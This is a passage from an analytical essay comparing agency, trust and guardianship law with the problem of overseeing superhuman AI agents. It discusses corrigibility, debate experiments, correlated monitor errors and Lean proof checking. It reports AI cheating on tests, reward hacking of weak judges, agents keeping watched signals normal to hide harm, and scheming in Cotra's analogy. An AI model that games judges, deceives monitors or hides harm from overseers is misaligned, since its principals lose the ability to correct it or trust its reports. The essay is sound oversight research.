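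If the principal lets the agent go further, she needs much less understanding to stop it or undo what it did than to redirect it. She still has to notice that something is wrong, but she can cancel a contract she does not understand because she dislikes the result. To get a better contract, she has to be able to say what was wrong, or at least which result she disliked.

Manipulation is a harder problem. A CAST agent has to explain things to its principal, and two accurate explanations can lead her to opposite decisions. If the agent can predict the effect of everything it tells her, the difference between informing her and steering her is hard to define. An agent that gets that difference slightly wrong could leave her free to give any order while arranging which orders she wants to give. Harms considers manipulation the hard part of corrigibility, and he has since acknowledged flaws in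 CAST that may require a serious revision.

The proposal also remains almost untested. Potham and Harms set out plans to train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed. Potham and Harms hope that a nearly corrigible AI would try to become more corrigible, since that would help it serve its principal. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who debated Harms in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, doubts that an early attempt at CAST would make a superintelligent AI behave better.

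I think CAST correctly identifies what the off-switch game lacks. An agent's duty under section 8.09 also does not depend on how good the principal's instructions are. The law can impose that duty on a person who already has other goals. But CAST requires developers to build an agent whose only goal is corrigibility, and nobody has shown that they can.

### Instructions with a check

A more modest proposal is to build AI that does what its principal means and checks with her before acting. Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, argues that developers will probably aim for this in the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). They would not have to specify human values precisely, which is very hard. The principal could also have the AI help keep itself aligned as it took on more complex tasks.

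Checking works well when a misunderstanding is visible in the plan. The owner could say no if the agent replied, "I will cut costs by offering your stock as security. Is that what you meant?" Checking works less well for the linked contracts, where she might approve the agent's summary and discover only later what she had agreed to.

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd is less confident that the approach is easy but more confident that developers will try it, and he regards it as the main target they already use. A reader asked him whether people could just tell such an AI to "take autonomous action to do the right thing". This is a valid instruction, but it requires almost no understanding from the principal because it leaves every decision to the agent. An AI that follows it therefore needs good values as much as one that never took instructions.

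The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude combines several of these ideas. Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude may refuse work it thinks unethical, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic wants this prohibition to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, which is when the agent in the off-switch game stops deferring. Anthropic also recognises that Claude may have to take active steps to let people oversee work it does quickly and with great skill.

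The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, putting OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. It tells models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. For longer tasks, it asks them to work within an agreed scope that covers acceptable side effects, when to pause for approval, and when to stop work unless someone renews it.

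Both documents describe what the developers want, and models do not always comply, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests showed.

### From methods to "stop"

Some instructions require more understanding from the principal to give well than others, and instructions about methods usually require the most. If the owner tells the agent to open every negotiation by asking for 15 per cent off, she needs to know how such negotiations go. If the agent is superhuman, she would usually get a worse result by choosing its methods, much as Lee Sedol would have weakened AlphaGo by choosing its moves.

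She can set a goal without knowing how to reach it, but she has to know what success includes. "Cut costs by 10 per cent" was a poor goal because it left out her stock.

Prohibitions are often easier. "Never pledge our stock" requires her to know of only one danger, and she can search the contracts to see whether the agent obeyed. But the agent could sell the stock to a supplier and agree to buy it back later, which exposes her to much the same risk without a pledge. She would do better to forbid any arrangement under which someone else could take her goods. That rule describes a consequence she understands, so it covers methods she has never heard of, but it doesn't cover kinds of harm she doesn't know about.

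The order is only approximate. A child could set the goal "win this game of Go", while a useful ban on some financial practices might take an expert to draft. But "stop" nearly always requires the least of the principal. To revoke an agent's authority under sections 3.06 and 3.10, she only has to make her decision known to the agent. She doesn't need to give a reason, have a good one, or propose an alternative.

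The law limits even this power. Under section 3.11, ending the agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority. If suppliers still reasonably believe that the agent acts for the owner, it may be able to bind her to new contracts until they hear otherwise, so she should tell them as well. She also ordinarily cannot revoke a "power given as security" under section 3.12. If a pledge validly gave a supplier the power to sell her goods when she failed to pay, that power would survive the agent's dismissal.

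Stopping an agent can also do damage. If the owner revokes its authority halfway through renegotiating 3,000 contracts, the agent may already have cancelled old supplies without securing new ones. She would be safer with an agent that had to keep a workable fallback at every stage. Designers would have to build this in beforehand, since she could not work out a fallback herself at short notice.

### Knowing when to stop

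One objection is that a principal who cannot follow her agent does not know when to stop it. Suppose the purchasing agent earns the owner $100,000, on average, between serious faults, and each fault costs her $20,000 a night until she stops the agent. She is $80,000 ahead if she stops it after one night, breaks even if she takes five, and loses $100,000 if she takes ten. A ten-night delay is plausible, given how long OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

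The objection is partly correct. The owner needs some understanding to know when to stop the agent, but much less than she would need to approve each contract. She can stop it because her bank balance looks wrong or a customer has complained, without knowing which of the 3,000 contracts is responsible. She also does not need to be right every time. If an unnecessary stop costs her $2,000 and a night of undetected harm costs $20,000, it is worth stopping the agent for a night whenever she thinks the chance that something is wrong exceeds 10 per cent, provided that one night is enough to find out whether it is.

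These signals fail when the harm is invisible until it is complete, as with a pledge. An agent that knew which signals she watched could also keep them normal, deliberately or because its training had rewarded it for doing so.

She can depend less on warning signs by having the agent stop unless she acts. Section 3.09 lets a principal and agent agree when authority will end, so the owner could arrange for the agent's authority to expire every morning unless she renewed it. The agent would then stop if she fell ill or lost track of events. But she would have to renew its authority hundreds of times a year, and might soon do so as automatically as programmers approve commands. A weekly renewal based on a few figures from her bank and customers would probably get more of her attention, and it would not rely on the agent's own account of its work.

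## Can other AI systems or mechanical checks do the understanding?

The wholesaler's owner could have a second AI read the 3,000 contracts overnight and alert her to any pledge. Principals have long used people this way. Shareholders, for example, appoint auditors to examine the accounts that managers prepare.

*Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) studies how agents can monitor one another, using the example of the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh. The bank lent to small groups of poor borrowers and made each member's future credit depend on whether the others repaid. It could not see how a borrower used her loan, but the other members of her group could, and they had a reason to care. An AI monitor may also see things that the principal can't, but it has no such stake in the outcome.

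Kolt calls AI monitors "promising—though potentially perilous". They are promising because they can keep up with other AI systems, and Anthropic's automated check has already caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. They are dangerous partly because people who trust a monitor will delegate more to the agent, so more damage is done when the monitor fails. Kolt adds that monitoring only identifies problems. To save PocketOS's database, a monitor would have had to block the command, because an alarm alone would have come too late.

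If the agent is superhuman, the monitor may have to be nearly as capable, and the owner may be no better at judging the monitor's reports than the agent's. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for this problem of how weaker overseers, usually with help from AI, can supervise stronger AI systems.

### How debate is meant to work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AI systems debate each other. Two equally capable systems take opposite sides of a question and argue in turn. A weaker judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. If developers also use debate for training, they reward the winner, which gives each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

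Judging a debate can be much easier than answering the question directly. The owner would need 100 working days to read every contract. But if one AI claims that no supplier can take her stock, and its opponent points to clause 14 of contract 1,847, she can check that clause in a few minutes. Debate can also make long arguments easier to judge. Suppose a plan depends on 1,024 steps, and in each round the opponent says which half of the remaining steps contains the error. After ten rounds, she has to judge only the one step that is left.

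Debate doesn't work if the owner can't judge the last step, or if the problem isn't in any single step. Each of the linked contracts was harmless on its own, so a critic would have to explain how they worked together, and the owner might not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one. A debate also can't reveal a flaw that both sides miss, and the judge may have biases that a skilled debater can exploit. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, but that depends on the judge.

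### What the experiments found

Debate had its early successes in experiments where the debaters knew more than the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. For AI judges the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. But the debaters could quote the passage, so some of the gain probably came from giving the judge evidence. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. In those tasks, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

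In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side oversees the other, and used the results to give each model Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about one game in 11. They then fitted curves relating general ability to skill at each game, and estimated how often an overseer would succeed if its general rating were 400 points below that of the system it oversees.

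| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge could succeed half the time by tossing a coin, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The estimates fall further as the gap grows. The exact figures matter little because they are extrapolated from simple games played by models that are now old. More capable judges did better on some sets of questions, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them, which is more encouraging.

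In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the second AI raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points with the main prompt, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. One of the judges that improved could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, so a judge can usefully assess answers it could not have produced.

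The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. Where it did not help, judges summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the need for checking is a serious problem for the owner, because if she can't check an objection, she can only decide which AI to believe.

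*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested non-expert human judges in five experiments covering 507 decisions. The questions concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic they judged. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer and participants could ask it questions.

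That is a real gain, but participants were still wrong 42 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. In another analysis, judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right three times in four, but only about 28 per cent of judgements were that confident. An owner who acted only when she felt sure would therefore leave most questions undecided and still get about a quarter of the rest wrong.

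AI judges benefited less reliably from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance. Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI may remove much of the benefit.

Debate may also improve the agent itself when developers use it in training. Wen and colleagues had shown that models trained on human approval learn to mislead their raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3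 per cent for a model trained on the true answers.

The stability matters more than the small two-point gain, because developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training if nobody knows the true answers. However, the result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

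The two AI systems can instead work through their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this improved on debate by 6.3 per cent for the weakest judges, but stronger judges did slightly worse with it. Weak judges apparently find it easier to check an agreement reached step by step than to judge a debate. But an agreement between two AI systems is much less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes.

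### Do AI systems share each other's mistakes?

Suppose the purchasing agent and the monitor each fail to recognise 10 per cent of pledges. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 1 per cent of pledges. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss 10 per cent, and the monitor will catch none of the pledges the agent missed.

Models fall somewhere in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine AI judges, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if the judges always erred together. The average was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

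*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such case. If the agent's and the monitor's errors were correlated to the same degree, both would miss a pledge about 4.5 per cent of the time. The monitor would then catch a little over half of the agent's misses, compared with 90 per cent if their errors were unrelated.

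The correlation varies with the task and the models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. On legal questions, which are closer to the owner's problem, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but someone who didn't already know the answer could not have told which one.

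Using models from different companies should help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion improved the accuracy of mixed panels of seven AI judges but not of panels of copies of one model. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixed panels still did worse than they would have with independent errors.

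The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. If that continues, the only monitors skilled enough to check a superhuman agent may be the ones most likely to make the same mistakes.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all the judges causes no disagreement among them. The owner would get no warning of such an error, because she would see the judges agree, just as they would if they were all right.

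### Checks that need no understanding

A mechanical check avoids this problem because it does not rely on anyone's judgement. The simplest kind is a test, like those Sumner used for Bun. But a program that sorts 1,000 test lists correctly may still fail on the next one, whereas a proof can show that it sorts every possible list correctly.

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The check requires no understanding of what the proof is about, and it rejects an invalid step no matter how clever or honest the author was.

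In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually need months or years to review a major result. At one month per manuscript, one expert would need about 60 years to review all 722.

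A reader can skip most of this work for a proof that has passed Lean's check, but only some of the proofs have. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) puts the number at 162, or 22 per cent, though this count comes from a single news site. OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said of an earlier set of research problems that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

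Even with a checked proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared to be natural numbers, which cannot be negative. An author who forgets this can prove a true theorem that is not the one they wanted. Experts therefore still have to check the translation into code, as Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* observes. This is usually far less work than following the proof, since a theorem that takes 100 pages to prove may take only a few lines to state.

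Some of a principal's requirements are easy to state exactly enough for a program to check. "Total cost at last year's volumes must fall by 10 per cent" is one, because it is arithmetic. "No contract may give anyone else a right to take our goods" is harder, but perhaps possible if the owner accepts only contracts built from a fixed list of clauses whose legal effects a lawyer has worked out once. A program could then reject any contract with a forbidden clause, including a sale with a promise to buy back, provided the lawyer had thought of such sales.

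"Without endangering deliveries" is even harder to check. The agent could prove that deliveries would continue if any one supplier failed, but only by assuming how much stock the business has and how long a replacement takes. The proof could not show that those assumptions are accurate. Many of the owner's other wishes, such as treating old suppliers decently, cannot be stated exactly.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of what principals want falls into each group. Limits are probably easier to state than goals, because a limit can concern one clause or one action, while a goal often depends on how the world responds. Where the owner can state a limit, a proof that a contract respects it gives her what Aghion and Tirole call hard information. She could refuse any contract without such a proof, and would not have to trust the agent or understand how it negotiated. But she might lose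 some good contracts that the agent could not prove safe.

### If the monitor knows, does the principal know?

Suppose a supplier means to charge $900 a crate but types $9. The purchasing agent accepts, and the monitor records the obvious mistake in a log that nobody reads. In many legal systems, a buyer who knows about such a mistake cannot hold the seller to the price. Whether the owner can enforce the $9 price may therefore depend on whether the law treats her as knowing what the monitor recorded.

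If the monitor were a human agent employed to look for irregularities, the law would probably treat the owner as knowing what the monitor found, because section 5.03 imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal. Imputation stops people from avoiding knowledge of inconvenient facts by hiring others to learn them. But if the same rule applied to an AI monitor that recorded 500 facts a night, the owner might be legally aware of all 500, however few she had read.

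Section 5.04 makes an exception when the agent acts adversely to the principal, intending to serve only its own purposes or someone else's. For example, if a supplier bribed a human inspector to ignore faulty goods, the owner would not ordinarily be treated as knowing what the inspector knew. Even then, courts will treat the owner as knowing it if necessary to protect a third party who dealt with the owner in good faith, or if the owner ratified the inspector's act or knowingly kept a benefit from it.

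The exception would rarely help with an AI monitor. A monitor that leaves something out because its training rewarded short reports is not serving only its own purposes, and it may not have purposes in the legal sense. Most failures to report would resemble a human inspector's carelessness, and the law imputes a careless agent's knowledge to the principal.

Singapore's Court of Appeal took another approach in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automatic program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of market prices. Quoine's system then forced some customers to buy ether, and B2C2's program sold it to them for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had included that price as a fallback in case market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

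Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. No human at B2C2 was involved in the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from writing the program until the trades took place. He had not known that the buyers would be acting under a mistake, so Quoine's argument failed and it was liable for reversing the trades. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades.

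The majority's approach suited a deterministic program, which always gave the same output for the same input and did only what its programmer had written. It works less well for a model that learns from data. The model's developers have never heard of the wholesaler's supplier, so a court that looked to their knowledge would find that they knew nothing about the $9 crates. Section 5.03, applied by analogy, would instead treat the owner as knowing about the mistake. Lord Mance's approach might also favour the supplier, since a reasonable buyer who saw the price would suspect an error.

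All three approaches decide whether the owner or the supplier bears the loss from the mistake. Imputation protects third parties but does not inform the principal. If a court also treated imputed knowledge as meeting ratification's requirement that a principal know the material facts, a principal who kept the savings could be bound by pledges that only her monitor had noticed. She can reduce this risk by having the monitor record less, but that makes the monitor less useful to her.

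### Who checks the monitor?

A principal who relies on a monitor needs a reason to trust it, and if she hires a second monitor to check the first, she needs a reason to trust that one too. Engels and colleagues studied a version of this called nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but all of them have to succeed. If five checks each work 90 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of checks, which is one when a game strongly favours the AI under supervision.

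The owner therefore has to end the chain of checks with something she can trust for another reason. A mechanical check is the cleanest choice. Lean's proof checker, for example, applies the same fixed rules however capable the agent becomes, and many people can inspect it. But a mechanical check covers only what she can state exactly.

She can also test the monitor on cases whose answers she already knows. Police departments in Oakland and New York have left marked wallets near officers to see whether they would hand them in. The owner could slip 59 contracts with pledges into the nightly batch. If the monitor finds all 59, she can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 pledges of that kind. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing panels of AI judges in a similar way, with a small set of trusted examples, to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.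 But she can plant only the faults she knows about, so the test would tell her little about whether the monitor could spot the danger in a set of linked contracts.

For unfamiliar faults, she might rely on someone who will pay if the monitor fails. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten formally checked results and says of the proofs that "we take responsibility for their correctness". That statement concerned scientific credit rather than money, but a company selling a monitor could promise to cover the losses from anything it missed. The company would then have a reason to test the monitor more thoroughly than she could. She could recover a loss without having foreseen the fault, provided that she noticed the loss and showed that the monitor should have prevented it, and that the company could still pay.

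## Does the law have a better model for someone who cannot follow?

Small children, people with dementia and patients in a coma cannot supervise anyone, yet somebody has to pay their bills and look after their property. Courts and legislatures worked on this problem long before AI. Their first solution was to end the agency when the principal lost capacity.

### When a principal loses capacity

*Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency* (Meiklejohn, 1986) explains that agency rests on the principal's ability to understand the agent's acts and approve or disapprove of them. On the traditional view, an agent whose principal has lost that ability should have no authority. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* (Mukatis, 1983) notes that the second Restatement, from 1958, gave a principal's loss of capacity much the same effect as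 death.

The rule protected people from agents they could no longer correct, but it also took away the agents' help when people most needed it. In a 1934 California case, an 87-year-old man had given his son authority to run his business until the final distribution of his estate. After the man lost capacity, a court barred the son from interfering with his father's property.

Other courts found ways around the rule. In *Campbell v. United States*, which Meiklejohn discusses, a healthy man of 62 gave his son a power of attorney (a document that lets an agent act for the person who signs it) covering all his affairs. Eleven years later the father had a cerebral haemorrhage. The next day the son used his father's money to buy a $200,000 government bond for about $155,000. The bond paid little interest, but the Treasury accepted such bonds at face value as payment for federal estate tax, so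 it would save the estate money if the father died soon. The father died 23 days later, and his estate probably saved about $20,000.

The government argued that the son's authority ended when his father lost capacity. The court upheld the purchase, but said that the father's heirs could have cancelled it, as could the father if he had recovered. The father almost certainly never knew about the bond. Meiklejohn thinks the results of such cases are often fair, but complains that the courts did not explain where the agent's authority came from, if not from the principal's control.

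The American Law Institute's current Restatement keeps the rule in a milder form. A principal's death ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it (section 3.07). A loss of capacity ends it only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable (section 3.08). If the wholesaler's owner had a stroke while her purchasing agent was renegotiating contracts, a human in the agent's place could continue until receiving such notice.

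### Choosing an agent for later

Section 3.08 also lets a principal sign a document that keeps the agent's authority in effect after she loses capacity, or that makes it take effect at that point. Lawyers call this a durable power of attorney. Virginia was the first state to allow one, in 1954, and every state now does. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006)*, a summary of the model law, powers of attorney first appeared in model legislation in 1969 as a cheap option for people whose assets were too modest to justify a trust or a guardianship.

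The model law, NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), makes a power of attorney durable unless the document provides otherwise. NCCUSL is the older name of the commission, a national conference of lawyers who draft laws for the states to adopt. The commission expected that agents would often act when the principal could not monitor them, so it set minimum duties that a power of attorney cannot remove. The agent must act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as it knows them. Otherwise, it must act in her best interest.

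Other people take over some of the checking from the principal. A long list of people can ask a court to review the agent's actions. If a court appoints someone to manage the principal's property, the agent must answer to that person as well as the principal, but only the court can reduce the agent's authority. The agent normally has to keep records, but has to show them only when a court, the principal, a guardian or certain others ask.

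NCCUSL gave up one check on agents to make these powers usable. Banks and other outsiders had often refused to deal with agents, so the Act generally requires them to accept a notarised power of attorney and in return does not require them to investigate the agent. For example, a supplier does not have to telephone the owner to ask whether she meant to pledge her stock.

Naming a second agent has drawbacks too. NCCUSL warns that two agents may fight for control of an incapacitated principal. Under the Act, an agent who knows that another is breaching its duties must warn the principal and, if she is incapacitated, take reasonable steps to protect her, but it has no duty to look for breaches. This suggests that an AI assigned to monitor another needs an express duty to look for them.

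Meiklejohn argues that the law should enforce a person's choice of an agent "who cannot be effectively supervised" only if the person followed formalities that made them think and left evidence of what they wanted. Someone who signs a durable power of attorney does so with incapacity in mind. Someone who turns on an AI agent they will never be able to follow makes a similar choice, often by clicking a button.

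### Trusts

In a trust, one person (the settlor) gives property to another (the trustee) to manage for the benefit of a third (the beneficiary). The trustee owes the beneficiary loyalty and care but does not take orders from them, so even a baby can be a beneficiary. If the trustee steals or is careless, an adult can sue on the baby's behalf, and a court can remove the trustee. Charitable trusts may have no particular beneficiary who could sue, so a state's attorney general can enforce them.

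A trust solves one problem that agency cannot, because the trustee's duties do not depend on the beneficiary understanding anything. The settlor has to understand enough to write sensible terms, but only once. But the terms can go out of date, and a settlor is no better than a principal at foreseeing what a superhuman agent might do.

A trustee also has to be a legal person, which software is not. If the wholesaler's owner put her business in trust for her granddaughter, the trustee would have to be a human or a company, and might well hire the same purchasing agent. The trustee would then be the principal who could not follow the agent.

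### Guardianship

If someone loses capacity without having made arrangements, a court can appoint a guardian to decide for them. Many states call a guardian who manages property a conservator. Guardians use two standards, which can conflict. "Substituted judgment" means trying to choose what the person would have chosen, and "best interest" means choosing what is best for the person.

Suppose a woman gave a tenth of her income to her church for fifty years and now has severe dementia. Substituted judgment favours continuing the gifts, but saving the money for her care may be in her best interest. NCCUSL gives substituted judgment priority in its rules for agents because it better protects her right to run her own life.

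An AI agent that could predict the owner's decisions with 99 per cent accuracy would be very good at substituted judgment where her past choices were a guide. But it could infer little from those choices about linking 3,000 contracts, which she had never considered. On such questions the agent would have to rely on its own view of her interests.

Guardianship also has a high threshold. The court must find that the person lacks capacity, judged by their own abilities rather than against the guardian's. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 expressly provides that an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. The wholesaler's owner is a competent adult with a very fast and skilful agent. If being unable to keep up with one's agent counted as incapacity, everyone would be eligible for guardianship once their AI agent was capable enough.

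### Help with deciding

Supported decision-making tries to leave the choice with the person. They pick supporters, often relatives or friends, who help them get information, understand the options and tell others what they have decided. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to provide access to this kind of support, and in 2015 Texas became the first US state to recognise formal agreements for it.

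This is the closest of these models to what AI researchers want from a corrigible agent, because the person remains in charge. It works if the supporter understands the decision and the person can understand the supporter. But a superhuman supporter could steer the choice through its explanations without anyone noticing. The person's time is also still limited, so the owner could use support for a few large decisions, but not for 3,000 contracts a night.

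| Arrangement | Who instructs | Who checks | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agency | The principal | The principal | The principal or the agent |
| Durable power, after loss of capacity | The principal, in advance | A court, if someone asks; any guardian | A court; the agent can resign |
| Trust | The settlor, in advance | Beneficiaries and courts | A court, the trust's own terms, or sometimes all the beneficiaries together |
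| Guardianship | The court sets the powers and the guardian decides | The court, mainly through accounts | The court |
| Supported decision-making | The person | The person, sometimes with outside help | The person |

### How well do outsiders check?

As the person does less of the checking, courts and relatives have to do more, and they have not always done it well. *Guardianships*, a 2010 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined 20 closed cases of abuse by guardians. The guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, an average of about $34,000 each. Courts had failed to screen the guardian adequately in 6 of the cases and had failed to oversee the guardian in 12.

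GAO staff also tested the screening by applying for guardian certification in four states under two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. They met the requirements in all four.

GAO chose cases in which abuse had already come to light, so they do not show how common abuse is. In 2016 it reported that the data were too poor to tell. The lack of good data is itself a bad sign, because courts had undertaken to protect these people. Courts scrutinize durable powers of attorney even less routinely, usually only when someone complains.

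Most of these failures could have been prevented without special skill. An official could have checked whether a Social Security number belonged to a dead person. Courts were short of time and staff, so more money would have helped. If a court audits one annual account in ten at random, a guardian who steals every year for five years has a 59 per cent chance of never facing an audit. If it audits half of them, the chance falls to 3 per cent. More audits would do much less against a guardian whose accounts no auditor could understand.

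### The eight-year-old heir

In a 2021 analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, an eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to help. The child has to hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would, such as where the child will live.

Cotra sorts the applicants into Saints, Sycophants and Schemers. Saints want what is good for the child in the long run. Sycophants will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Schemers want the company for their own purposes and will behave well until they have it.

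The child can think of several tests, but none works. If the applicants explain their strategies, the child will choose the one that sounds best, which may be terrible. If the child looks for someone who makes the same decisions the child would, the winner may run the company as an eight-year-old would, or may be a Schemer pretending to agree with the child. The child could also give each applicant a trial and see who makes the most money or makes the child happiest, but Sycophants and Schemers would both do well, for different reasons.

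In the analogy, the child stands for a human developer who trains a powerful model by rewarding behaviour that looks good. Cotra says the analogy is imperfect and reports that optimists think it treats models too much like people. They doubt that models will have long-term goals, or expect training to produce a Saint fairly easily.

A real heir would have outside help, as Robin Hanson's rich child did. A court would appoint a guardian for the money, and the judge could read the applicants' references and ask an accountant about their plans. The court could also require a bond to cover theft, and it would expect the guardian to submit accounts. At 18, the heir could demand those accounts, hire an expert to review them, and sue. A guardian who expects this has a reason to behave well while the heir is still eight.

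Neither protection would be available against an agent more capable than every human. The judge and the accountant could follow its work little better than the child could, and the principal would not grow up to be its equal. Better tools might help people catch up later, but the money could be gone by then.

A court could still use protections that do not rely on outwitting the guardian. For instance, it can put a child's money in a blocked account, so that the bank will release it only on a court order, however well the guardian argues. But the guardian might persuade the judge to sign the order, and a company could not do business with all its money in a blocked account.

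AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which quotes a later version of the analogy, also gives the counterargument that people do not generally lose power by owning software far better than they are, even when it makes many decisions in carrying out their wishes. This is a good reason not to treat inferiority alone as proof of danger. But most such software does a narrow job whose results its owner can judge, such as planning a driver's route to the airport, while the heir is hiring someone to run everything.

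### Building loyalty into the agent

If outsiders cannot check the agent, developers might try to give it a trustee's loyalty. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors propose that AI systems should put their users' interests first, and should minimise and reveal conflicts of interest. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman set out a design procedure. The designer must work out the system's context, identify its principals, assess their best interests, and then make the system loyal to those interests and suitably careful. Benthall and Shekman propose this partly because consent is weak when people use systems they do not understand.

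These proposals would help with the common problem of assistants that quietly serve the company that made them. A shopping assistant with a duty of loyalty could not favour sponsored products and hide the sponsorship. The proposals are less helpful when an agent sincerely tries to serve its user but is mistaken about what is good for them. The designer assesses the user's good beforehand, as a settlor does, but somebody still has to check whether the agent serves it.

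### Obeying the law before the principal

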